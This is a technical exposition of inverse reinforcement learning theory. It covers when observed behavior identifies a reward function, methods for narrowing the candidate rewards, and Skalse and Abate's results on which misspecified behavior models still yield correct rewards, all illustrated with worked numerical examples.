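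The take-or-wait example fails this test because no action leads back to S. A function that is 1 at S and 0 elsewhere has an expected next value of 0 whatever the agent does, which is why the level of the rewards at S could not be identified.

Most environments with more varied actions seem to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. They also tested a grid of 100 cells in which some moves go to a random neighboring cell. Observing one expert when 40 percent of moves were random and another when 20 percent were random was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Observing two experts with different discount factors on the same grid was also enough.

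These results do not cover rewards that depend on the next state. Successor redistribution cannot be detected at any discount factor, so varying the discount factor does not remove this ambiguity, but varying the odds of the outcomes does. If an even gamble between A and B is worth 2 to the agent and a 60:40 gamble is worth 2.4, then A must be worth 4 and B must be worth 0. Determining the rewards for an action with ten possible outcomes takes at least ten different sets of odds.

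### How different the environments must be

Passing the rank test guarantees an answer only with perfect data. In the take-or-wait example, the observer finds m by dividing the difference between two measured gaps by 0.1, which multiplies any measurement error by 10. With 1,000 observed choices at each discount factor, the standard error of m is about 0.9. If the two discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, the standard error is about 9.6, and the observer needs around 100,000 choices at each to bring it back down to 0.9. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies cause only small errors in the solution. The transition probabilities are usually estimates too, and Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which the estimated matrices must pass the test.

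Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of the angles between sets of reward changes. Each environment has its own set of changes that leave behavior unchanged, and the more these sets differ in direction, the better the combined data narrow the possible rewards. If the reward for taking is fixed at 10, the candidate rewards at each discount factor form a line in the plane of w and m. The lines cross at 3.3 degrees for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, 0.3 degrees for 0.9 and 0.89, and 36 degrees for 0.9 and 0.1.

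Such data is hard to find, because the observer has to know both discount factors and be sure that the reward is the same in both data sets. Two people with different patience may well have different tastes too. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert adapt as the environment changes, which is common in economics and finance.

### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant when the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes over time regardless of what the agent does. Weather is an example. A bonus for every sunny day has no effect on the agent's behavior, so no observer can detect it.

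The bonus does not affect which policy is optimal, though, as long as the agent cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the less demanding question of when every reward that fits two experts also produces an optimal policy in a third environment. They find that this happens exactly when observing an expert in the third environment would not narrow the candidate rewards any further.

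The take-or-wait example meets this condition for any new discount factor. Every reward that fits the agent at 0.9 and 0.8 has m = 12 and x − w = 10, so the gap is 12γ − 10 for every γ. More generally, two discount factors are enough to predict behavior at all others if some action commutes with every other action, meaning that the order in which the agent takes the two doesn't affect where it ends up.

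In one experiment, wind pushed the agent one extra cell on a grid, in a random direction at each step. The reward was not identifiable, and using more than four experts with different wind distributions gave no further information about it. A policy trained on the reward recovered from four experts was optimal under a wind distribution that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

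A second experiment used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The environment had 400 states, and the two observed firms faced fluctuations with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification, but the recovered reward still predicted behavior correctly when the standard deviation was 0.6. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment raised the rank of the enlarged matrix to 803, which was enough to recover the three weights exactly.

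### Environments chosen by the observer

An observer who can design the environments relies less on chance to narrow the possible rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let an experimenter choose the transition function and then watch how the agent behaves. If the experimenter can choose any transition function, a binary search can find the reward.

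In the drinks example, the observer can search by offering a choice between coffee and a machine that serves tea with probability p and water otherwise. If the true rewards are 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for water, an optimal agent prefers the machine when p is above 0.9. It chooses coffee at p = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the machine at 0.9375. Coffee's reward must therefore lie between 87.5 and 93.75 percent of the way from water's to tea's. Each further choice halves that range, so ten choices in total narrow it to less than 0.1 percentage points.

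According to Cao and colleagues, this approach identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant. The scale remains unknown because an optimal agent makes no mistakes from which to infer it. In practice, experimenters can rarely build any environment they like, and observing an agent may be expensive. Amin and Singh therefore also consider choosing from a limited set of environments the few that rule out the most candidate rewards.

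Villin and colleagues' active method applies this idea to MCE agents. It searches for environments where behavior depends on the combinations of feature weights that earlier environments did not determine.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh consider a machine that acts for a person in a sequence of tasks. The person demonstrates the right behavior only when the machine surprises them by acting badly, and the machine tries to keep the number of surprises low. The goal is to do well on new tasks, and doing so may not require knowing the whole reward.

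### Opponents who respond

In a game, the other players are part of the environment. Suppose a poacher can raid a reserve or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0. One possible reward function gives 10 for a raid when no rangers are there and −6 when they are. Another gives 3 when no rangers are there and 1 when they are. If rangers patrol half the time, a raid is worth 2 on average under both rewards, so the poacher raids in either case. If they patrol 80 percent of the time, a raid is worth −2.8 under the first reward and 1.4 under the second, so the extra patrols would deter the poacher only under the first.

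Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They prove that in some games, a leader who only has data on the follower's response to one fixed policy can't guarantee, with probability above one half, that its loss will be below a certain positive amount. This holds for any fixed policy, any algorithm and any amount of data.

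Their remedy is for the leader to experiment over K rounds. In each round, the leader uses its current estimate of the follower's reward to pick the policy that should draw the most informative response, then updates the estimate. After K rounds, the leader's expected loss is proportional to √(d/K), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the follower's reward. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the loss. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

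The guarantee requires an initial exploration phase whose length grows exponentially with the possible size of the follower's reward. It also assumes that the follower responds to each policy according to its immediate interest, but a poacher who knew the rangers were experimenting might have reason to mislead them. In a simulated anti-poaching task with 50 random seeds, the active method roughly matched or outperformed five alternatives. Three of these had the advantage of samples from an equilibrium of the game, which the active method did not need.

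### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with data from only one environment can narrow the candidates by assuming more about the reward. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state usually rules out potential shaping, which adds a term that varies with the action. Rolland and colleagues point out that a single noisy expert is enough to identify a state-only reward, up to a constant, under the same condition on the transition function that makes two discount factors sufficient for a state-action reward.

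If the assumption is false, it can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward. In the take-or-wait example, it implies that taking and waiting give the same reward, so the observed gap of 0.8 must come entirely from M. The observer then infers a reward of 0.89 at M, when the true reward is 12. Adding data from γ = 0.8 would reveal the mistake, because those data would give −0.5 instead. With only one discount factor, the observer would not notice it.

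Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to separate reward from shaping in the agent's motivation. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learning policy, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a potential term. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, at the exact optimum of this training, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The method therefore has no more information than the policy contains.

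The right reward can be extracted from that score only if the reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the exact optimum. Kang argues that dropping any of these conditions brings back the shaping ambiguity.

### Deadlines

A deadline can serve as a second environment. With at least two steps left, the agent at S compares 10.8 with 10, a gap of 0.8. With one step left, it can no longer collect anything at M, so it compares only the rewards for waiting and taking, a gap of −10. The difference between the two gaps is 0.9m = 10.8, so m = 12.

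Cao and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues (2021) with analyzing this setting for deterministic environments, and extend the analysis to random ones. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know any reward that depends on the final state. One necessary condition is that, for some number N, the agent could be in any state after exactly N steps. An agent that moves one square horizontally or vertically at each step on a chessboard violates this condition, because it always alternates between black and white squares. A bonus for black squares therefore has no effect on its choices.

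In a deterministic environment, a task of d + 1 steps reveals the reward up to a constant if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. The observer needs many complete runs because the agent's policy is different at every step.

### Fixing one payoff in every state

Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often setting it to zero. For example, an economist studying when a bus company replaces its engines could use replacement as the anchor, treating its cost as known and inferring the cost of keeping an old engine running.

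Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough to identify everything else. Kang's version of the proof sets the anchor's reward to zero in the formula for an MCE agent:

V(s) = γ E[ V(s') ] − α log π(anchor | s)

The average is over the states that the anchor action leads to. This is an ordinary value equation with −α log π(anchor | s) as the reward, so it has exactly one solution. Once the observer knows V, they can use the same formula to calculate the reward of every other action.

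Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions even though the model fits the observed behavior perfectly. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second matters to someone using the reward in a new environment.

Suppose the observer of the take-or-wait agent sets the rewards for taking and for collecting at M to zero. The gap of 0.8 then implies a reward of 0.8 for waiting, and the model correctly predicts that the agent waits 69 percent of the time at γ = 0.9. It also predicts 69 percent at γ = 0.8, where the agent actually waits 40 percent of the time.

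Some predictions do not depend on the anchor. If the agent receives an extra reward of 1 for taking, while γ stays at 0.9, the gap falls from 0.8 to −0.2 under every candidate reward, and the agent waits 45 percent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), among others, that identifies classes of predictions that do not depend on the anchor. An economist can check whether a prediction belongs to one of these classes before worrying about the anchor.

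### Simple rewards

Another way to narrow the possible rewards is to prefer simple ones. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the agent's reward may change between steps. This makes the reward more ambiguous than usual, because the observer can choose a new potential at every step. They look for the reward that changes least often.

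The algorithm works backward from the last step. It extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy throughout, then starts a new one. Each switch comes as early as possible, so no other explanation can have fewer switches. The reward chosen for a later period does not limit how far an earlier period can extend, because applying the same shaping at every step can compensate for a different choice while keeping the reward constant.

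A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, with weights that change over time. The features are unknown, unlike the firm's, and the algorithm looks for the fewest that can explain the behavior. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier approximation. In tests on grid worlds, both versions gave rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. But the simplest explanation need not be the true one, for instance if a person's tastes drift gradually.

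### Asking for comparisons

A person can also say which of two pieces of behavior is better. Skalse and colleagues analyze comparisons in which the person is more likely to make a mistake when the two returns are close:

P(second preferred) = exp(β G₂) / ( exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂) )

With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of 10 and 12, the person prefers the whole sequence of waiting and then collecting over taking 69 percent of the time. The observer already knew this from the agent's behavior. But the person can also compare fragments, such as the single step of collecting at M with the single step of taking. They prefer collecting 88 percent of the time if the rewards are 10 and 12, and 73 percent if the rewards are 1 and 2. Comparing a step with no step shows the level of its reward. With unlimited noisy comparisons of all fragments, the observer can determine the reward of every possible transition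 exactly.

Comparisons made without mistakes reveal less than comparisons with mistakes. Somebody who always prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water could have rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for the three drinks, or 10, 1 and 0. Comparing longer fragments may help. With γ = 0.9, two coffees on consecutive days are worth 17.1 under the first reward and 1.9 under the second, while tea followed by water is worth 10 under both, so the person's choice between them would show which of the two rewards is right. How much the observer can learn depends on which fragments the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons never determine the scale of the reward, and that in some environments they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

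Error-free comparisons and noisy behavior complement each other because a comparison can show which of two outcomes, A or B, a person prefers, and behavior can show how much an even gamble between them is worth. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. They also say that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, which is another reason to collect data from several environments.

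### Choosing among the candidates that remain

Even without further data or assumptions, the machine has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick an arbitrary candidate reward, which may be far from the true one and often fails in new environments. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. The rest minimize the average loss over the candidates.

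Expected return is a linear function of the reward, so a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward, called the centroid. To maximize average return, the machine only needs to find the centroid and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the centroid under each of the three standard behavior models.

Weighting the candidate rewards is difficult. They have no limit in size, so the machine has to restrict itself to a bounded set. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favors some policies before any data arrive. Suppose M offers two ways of collecting, each with its own reward. If all rewards are drawn evenly from that range, an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 waits in 62 percent of cases, only because it can choose the better of two rewards at M. Lazzati and Metelli instead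 construct weights that make every policy equally likely beforehand.

Their weights remove this bias, but any such rule still adds information that did not come from the behavior. Suppose γ = 0.8 and the observer knows that taking gives 10. The observer then averages evenly over a range of values for c, the potential of M. If the range is −10 to 12, the average is 1 and the machine correctly takes the 10, but if the range is 0 to 12, the average is 6 and the machine waits.

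### What the remedies assume about the agent

Every remedy based on noisy behavior uses a behavior model to convert choice frequencies into reward gaps, and more data of the same kind may not reveal that the model is wrong. The earlier MCE agent has two equally good ways of collecting 12 at M. An observer who mistakes it for a Boltzmann-rational agent infers a reward of 12.69 at M. At a second discount factor, γ = 0.8, the agent waits 54 percent of the time, exactly as a Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward would, so the new data appear to confirm the wrong reward.

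A wrong model can be easier to detect in larger environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, two environments provide 40 equations for 20 unknown values, so a wrong model may leave no solution. The observer then knows that an assumption has failed, though not which one. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to agents whose preference for randomness differs from the entropy bonus, but the observer must still know that preference.

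Restricting rewards to depend only on state, using anchors, and preferring simple rewards each add an assumption about the reward to the one about behavior, and either assumption can be wrong. Averaging the candidate rewards to find their centroid also depends on the behavior model, because the model determines which rewards are candidates. If the model excludes the true reward, averaging the others does not recover it.

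Experiments with an optimal agent depend less on the exact form of the noise. A single mistake by the agent can send the binary search in the wrong direction, but the observer can offer each choice several times and use the option the agent picks most often. This works whenever the agent picks the better option more than half the time.

Interpreting comparisons requires a model of how a person judges options, but not of how the person plans. Suppose someone gives the wrong answer in 10 percent of comparisons, however much the options differ in reward. An observer who assumes the formula above with β = 1 would infer a gap of 2.2 between tea and coffee, and the same gap between tea and water. The majority answers would still give the right order.

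## Which wrong behavior models still give the right reward

If a person chooses the option they like less 10 percent of the time, whatever the stakes, an observer who models them with the Boltzmann formula can tell whether they prefer tea or coffee but misjudges how strongly. Whether an error in the behavior model matters therefore depends on the error and on what the observer wants to know. In a 2023 AAAI paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors matter for the three standard models.

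### When a wrong model is good enough

Let f be the behavior model that the observer assumes and g the one that produces the behavior. If the true reward is R, an observer with unlimited data sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R_H such that f(R_H) = g(R). Many rewards may fit, and the observer could choose any of them. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if, for every true reward R, all the rewards that fit are equivalent to R.

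They use two standards of equivalence. The stricter one requires the same policy ordering, and the looser one only the same optimal policies. For either standard, the full definition has four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different.

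The first condition is the main one, with R₁ as the inferred reward and R₂ as the true one. The second ensures that the observer never sees behavior that the assumed model can't explain. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with positive probability, so no reward exactly fits somebody who never orders water. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that is never taken as very rare, in which case this condition matters little. The fourth only ensures that the assumed model is wrong.

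The third condition requires that the assumed model, although false, would give the right reward if it were true. The table, adapted from an example in Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper, shows what this condition rules out. R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, and so are R₃ and R₄, but R₂ and R₃ are not.

| True reward | Policy the observer expects (f) | Policy the agent follows (g) |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | π₁ | π₁ |
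| R₂ | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | π₃ | π₃ |

An observer who sees π₁ infers R₁, and one who sees π₃ infers R₄. Each inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. But an observer who saw π₂ couldn't tell whether the reward was R₂ or R₃. The observer avoids this problem only because the agent happens never to follow π₂, and Skalse and Abate don't count that coincidence as robustness.

Under this definition, an observer using a wrong model f cannot be sure of identifying the reward up to equivalence unless an observer who knew the correct model g could do so too. Suppose two rewards lead to the same policy under g, so the observer who knew g could not tell them apart. If f is robust to misspecification with g, some third reward leads to that policy under f, and it must be equivalent to both of the first two. The first two are therefore equivalent to each other, so the observer who knew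 g did not need to tell them apart.

### The central lemma

Suppose f would work if it were true. Skalse and Abate prove that f is then robust to misspecification with a different model g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some function that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the agent must behave exactly as the observer would expect from somebody with a different but equivalent reward.

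To prove this, suppose first that g has this form. The observer sees f(t(R)) and infers some R_H with f(R_H) = f(t(R)). Because f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were the true model, R_H is equivalent to t(R), and therefore to R. For the converse, suppose f is robust to misspecification with g. For each R, f produces the policy g(R) from some reward. Let t(R) be one such reward. Then f(t(R)) = g(R), so t(R) is equivalent to R by the definition of robustness.

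The lemma lets an observer find every error that a model f is robust to by listing the reward changes that are harmless for the purpose at hand and checking how each one alters the policy f predicts. If a change alters the prediction, it gives a different model, and the observer can safely use f to interpret behavior that follows that model. Otherwise, it gives back f itself.

A behavior model therefore tolerates some error only if its predictions depend on details that are irrelevant to the reward's intended use. If the predicted policy changes exactly when the reward changes in a relevant way, the model tolerates no error.

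### A wrong noise level

Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling are the only changes to a reward function that preserve its ranking of all policies. The first two do not affect a Boltzmann-rational policy, and scaling has the same effect as changing β. The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to a wrong value of β, but to no other error.

In the take-or-wait example with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the agent waits with probability 0.69. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers from this that the two action values differ by 0.4 instead of 0.8. All inferred rewards are then half as large as they should be, for instance 5 for taking and 6 for collecting at M instead of 10 and 12, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

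Halving the rewards matters if the observer compares them with something on another scale. For example, if the observer overestimates one person's β by a factor of two, a machine that weighs that person's interests against someone else's will give them half the weight it should.

The true β can depend on the reward function as a whole. For example, some people may concentrate harder when more is at stake in the task. But β must not vary from one situation to the next. Suppose somebody makes two unrelated choices, one in the morning and one in the evening. The better option is worth 1 more in the morning and 2 more in the evening. Their β is 1 in the morning but drops to 0.25 by evening because they are tired. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers gaps of 1 and 0.5. The observer would therefore prioritize getting the morning choice right, although the evening choice matters twice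 as much to the person (ignoring the small effect of discounting).

The MCE model is similarly robust to a wrong weight α and to no other error. If the observer assumes α = 2 when it is 1, the inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be.

Skalse and Abate give a reason to expect the same pattern in other models. If a model's policy varies continuously with the reward but does not depend on the reward's scale, then shrinking any reward toward zero leaves the policy unchanged. By continuity, that policy must be the one for zero reward, so the model predicts the same policy for every reward and is useless. Any useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale for some rewards, even though scale does not affect how a reward ranks policies.

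### Agents that pick their best actions most often

If the observer only wants to find the optimal policies, many more reward changes are harmless, and the Boltzmann model is robust to many more errors. Skalse and Abate prove that it is robust to an agent's behavior exactly when the agent takes every action with positive probability and its most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. The tired person above meets this condition, since they still choose the better option most often in the evening.

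Suppose a person errs in 10 percent of choices. Their rewards are 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for water, and they order tea on 90 percent of days and each of the other drinks on 5 percent. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 2.9 more than either alternative. The observer correctly ranks tea first but wrongly concludes that coffee and water are equally good. If tea runs out, a machine with this reward could serve water instead of coffee, which would give the person 9 less reward.

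Choosing equally good options at different rates can violate the condition. If tea and coffee are equally good, but the person orders tea 60 percent of the time and coffee 35 percent, the observer wrongly concludes that coffee is worse. This error breaks the equivalence, but a machine that always serves tea as a result does no harm, since tea is as good as coffee. The violation is more serious when the person knows which option is better but usually gives in to the other one, because the observer then gets the best option wrong.

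The MCE model is robust to a different set of agents for this purpose. By the lemma, these agents behave like an MCE agent whose reward has the same optimal policies as their own. Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive description of this set, because an MCE agent's most frequent action may not be its best one.

### Why the optimality model tolerates nothing

In a behavior model where an optimal agent takes all its best actions, two rewards lead to the same behavior exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Any reward change that alters the predicted behavior therefore also changes the optimal policies, so the model is not robust to any error.

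Suppose an observer assumes that people choose optimally and watches a Boltzmann-rational person order drinks. With unlimited data, the observer eventually sees the person order tea, coffee and water, and has to conclude that all three are equally good. In practice an observer might dismiss rare orders as slips, but would then be using a different behavior model.

The optimality model is inadequate for ranking all policies even when it is true, because seven possible sets of best drinks can't distinguish between infinitely many rankings of policies. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions.

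| Assumed model | Errors tolerated when ranking all policies | Errors tolerated when finding optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A wrong β | Any noise, if the best actions remain the most frequent |
| MCE | A wrong α | Agents that act like an MCE agent with the same optimal policies |
| Optimal | None, and inadequate even if true | None |

### Mistaking one kind of noise for another

An observer can rank all policies from either kind of noisy policy if they know which kind it is. If they confuse the two, they can get the ranking backwards.

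Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between two rooms. The first room has ten options that are all worth 0, and the second has a single option worth 1. The task ends when the agent picks an option. An MCE agent with α = 1 values the second room at 1 and the first at log 10, or about 2.30, because it can randomize there. After discounting, these values are 0.90 and 2.07, so the agent enters the room of worthless options with probability 0.76.

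An observer who mistakes this for a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 infers that the first room is worth 1.17 more than the other. If entering a room gives no reward in itself, the observer must conclude that each of the ten options is worth 1.30 more than the single option in the other room, when each is actually worth 1 less. Only the choice of room affects the reward, so the inferred reward ranks all policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and the STARC distance between the two is 1.

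The reverse mistake can be just as bad. If each of the ten options is worth 1 and the single option is worth 0, a Boltzmann-rational agent enters the room with ten options 71 percent of the time. An observer who assumes an MCE agent would expect it to enter that room more often than this even if the ten options were worthless, and so infers that the single option is worth 1.30 more than each of the others.

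The harm from confusing the two models depends on the amount of noise. If the MCE agent in the first example has α = 0.1, the bonus for ten options is only 0.23, and the agent picks the room with the valuable option all but about one time in a thousand. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 then infers a difference of 0.77 instead of 1, and still ranks the rooms correctly. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every reward, but the two models agree closely when the noise is small compared with the differences in reward.

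### A wrong discount factor

The observer can also have the right kind of model but the wrong parameters. Suppose the take-or-wait agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The observer knows β and that taking gives 10, but assumes γ = 0.8. Let w be the reward for waiting and m the reward for collecting. The agent's choices show a gap of 0.8, so the observer accepts any rewards with

w + 0.8m = 10.8.

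With the agent's real discount factor, waiting is worth w + 0.9m, which equals 10.8 + 0.1m for all of these candidates.

| Waiting (w) | Collecting (m) | Value of waiting at γ = 0.9 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 12.15 | Wait |
| 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 | Wait |
| 17.2 | −8 | 10 | Tie |
| 26.8 | −20 | 8.8 | Take |

In the last row, the observer believes the agent loves waiting and hates what comes after. A machine that uses this reward with γ = 0.9 takes the 10, although the agent prefers to wait.

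If the machine plans with γ = 0.8 instead, every candidate makes waiting worth 10.8, so the machine waits. But with the true rewards and the same γ, waiting is worth only 9.6 and taking is better, so every candidate leads to the wrong action.

Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping does not change the policy that a model predicts, the model is not robust to any error in the discount factor. This holds even if the observer only wants the optimal policies, and regardless of which discount factor is used to judge the result. The theorem covers all three standard models and every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

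The proof relies on the transfer theorems. The assumed discount factor differs from the agent's, so at least one of them differs from the one used for judging. If the assumed factor differs, the rewards that fit the behavior include some with different optimal policies, so the model would fail even if it were true. If the agent's factor differs, an observer cannot distinguish some agents whose rewards have different optimal policies, because they behave identically.

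It can be hard to tell afterward which discount factor an agent used, even for an artificial agent, and people often do not use a constant discount factor at all.

### Wrong transition probabilities

The same result holds for the transition function, with successor redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 can choose between a sure 1 and the earlier even gamble between A and B, with rewards of 4 and 0. It chooses the gamble 73 percent of the time, which shows that the gamble is worth 2. An observer who thinks A has a 60 percent chance accepts any rewards with 0.6A + 0.4B = 2, including 10 for A and −10 for B. At the actual odds, those rewards make the gamble worth 0, so a machine that used them with the correct odds would take the sure 1.

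The theorem also applies when the observer knows the environment perfectly and the agent does not, as with the person who walks to a closed cafe.

More detailed models of choice have the same problem if they start from the same action values. Skalse and Abate prove that if an intermediate quantity is not robust to some error, nothing computed from it is robust to that error either, as long as the assumed version of the quantity can take every value that the actual version can. Action values do not change under successor redistribution, so no policy that depends on the reward only through action values is robust to a wrong transition function.

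### Allowing a small error in the reward

The results so far require the inferred reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that an almost correct discount factor or transition function would give a similar ranking of policies, but left the question open. They later answered it using a second definition, which only requires the inferred reward to be within STARC distance ε of the true one.

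The central lemma also holds for the Boltzmann and MCE models. An observer who uses either model tolerates exactly those agents that behave as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. Suppose somebody's rewards are 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for water, but they choose like a Boltzmann-rational person for whom coffee is worth 10.5. The observer wrongly infers that coffee is best, but the inferred reward is only 0.07 away from the true one, and serving coffee loses 1 out of a possible 10.

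Oddly, under this definition a wrong model can have a better guarantee than the right one. Suppose two rewards at opposite ends of a set of candidates lead to the same behavior. An observer with the right model could pick one when the other is the true reward. A wrong model might always lead the observer to a reward in the middle, which is at most half as far from the true one.

Allowing a small error in the inferred reward does not help when the assumed discount factor or transition function is wrong. However close it is to the actual one, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. If the agent's parameter differs from the one used to judge the inferred reward, agents with almost opposite rewards can behave identically, so any reward the observer infers must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of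 their rewards. If the assumed parameter is the one that differs, the rewards that fit the observed behavior under the assumed model include almost opposite ones.

As with transfer, small errors cause reversals only when the inferred rewards are large. In the take-or-wait example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 gets the choice wrong only if the inferred reward is below −80 for collecting and above 82 for waiting.

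### Algorithms for mismatched environments

A positive result is possible when the size of rewards is limited. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another. For example, a car might learn from demonstrations on a different car. The learner knows its own transition function but not the expert's. It uses the standard MCE method, which looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert does.

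They assume that the reward depends only on the state. An action that works well in the expert's environment may work badly in the learner's, so the learner should copy the states the expert visits rather than its actions.

Let π₁ be the policy that the learner would have found from demonstrations in its own environment, and π₂ the policy it finds from the mismatched ones. Viano and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return between them, measured by the true reward in the learner's environment, is at most

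γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The distance d comes from adding up, for each state and action, the absolute differences between the two environments' transition probabilities, and taking the largest total. If a move is one percentage point more likely to end in a slip, d is 0.02. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is then at most 1.8, while returns can range from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it guarantees nothing. They also show that the bound is tight, meaning that no better one of this form holds in general.

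This guarantee is compatible with the negative theorems because it concerns how well the learner performs, not whether it has found the right reward. A learner that visits roughly the same states as the expert can perform well without identifying the expert's reward.

The mismatch can also leave the learner with no solution, because there may be no policy in its own environment that visits states as often as the expert did. Skalse and Abate exclude this same problem by requiring that the assumed model can produce everything the observer might see.

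To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an adversary. The adversary picks the worst transition function from a set around the learner's own, and the learner finds a policy that still does reasonably well. This treats the expert's unknown environment as a disturbed version of the learner's. They rewrite the problem as a two-player game, which lets the learner train using only its own environment. In their experiments, on both finite and continuous tasks, this method was more stable under mismatch than the standard one. Someone has to choose the size of the set, and a larger set makes the learner more cautious.

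### Would a preference for simple rewards help?

The definition of robustness requires every reward that fits to be equivalent to the true one. It doesn't account for the inductive bias of real algorithms, which is a tendency to prefer some of the fitting rewards over others, often small or simple ones. The negative theorems are therefore open to the objection that no sensible algorithm would infer 26.8 for waiting and −20 for collecting.

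Skalse and Abate respond by changing the definition to include an inductive bias, which they describe as a rule that picks one fitting reward for each policy. They require only that this reward be equivalent to the true one. They then prove that, for any such rule, a model tolerates exactly the same errors as under the original definition. The rule depends only on the policy, so if two rewards lead to the same policy, it picks the same reward for both. If the two are not equivalent, the reward it picks is wrong for at least one of them.

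The take-or-wait example shows how a preference for small rewards can fail. Suppose again that the observer assumes γ = 0.8 for an agent whose γ is 0.9, and knows that taking gives 10. Among the rewards that fit, the observer now picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares. For the original agent, these are about 6.6 for waiting and 5.3 for collecting, which correctly make waiting the better choice at γ = 0.9. But consider another agent with a true reward of 10.8 for collecting. Waiting is worth 9.72 to this agent, so it prefers to take. The observer picks about 5.9 for waiting and 4.7 for collecting, which make waiting worth 10.2 at γ = 0.9. The machine therefore wrongly chooses to wait, even though none of the inferred rewards is large or strange.

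The proof depends on requiring that the assumed model would work if it were true. Without it, some rules would help. For example, an observer who always assigned zero to collecting would infer 10.8 for waiting in the first case and 9.72 in the second. Both values lead to the right choice at γ = 0.9, because an immediate reward is worth the same under any discount factor. However, this rule is no more useful than copying the agent, because it only restates the agent's current preference between the two actions and gives no information about what the agent would do if M were closer or the delay longer.

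If the inferred reward only has to be close to the true reward, not exactly equivalent to it, a rule for choosing among the candidates can help by picking one near the middle. But this can at most halve the worst error. When two candidates are almost opposite, even the middle is a distance of about 0.5 from one of them.

An inductive bias is more useful if the true reward is also known to be simple. Suppose the true reward belongs to a restricted set with 95 percent probability, and the algorithm picks a reward from this set whenever one fits the data, making sure that its pick fits too. If the model is robust within the set, the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one with at least 95 percent probability. Skalse and Abate show that modeling errors that are harmless for all rewards remain harmless within any such set. Other errors may become harmless, because the set may exclude all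 the rewards for which they lead to a wrong inference.

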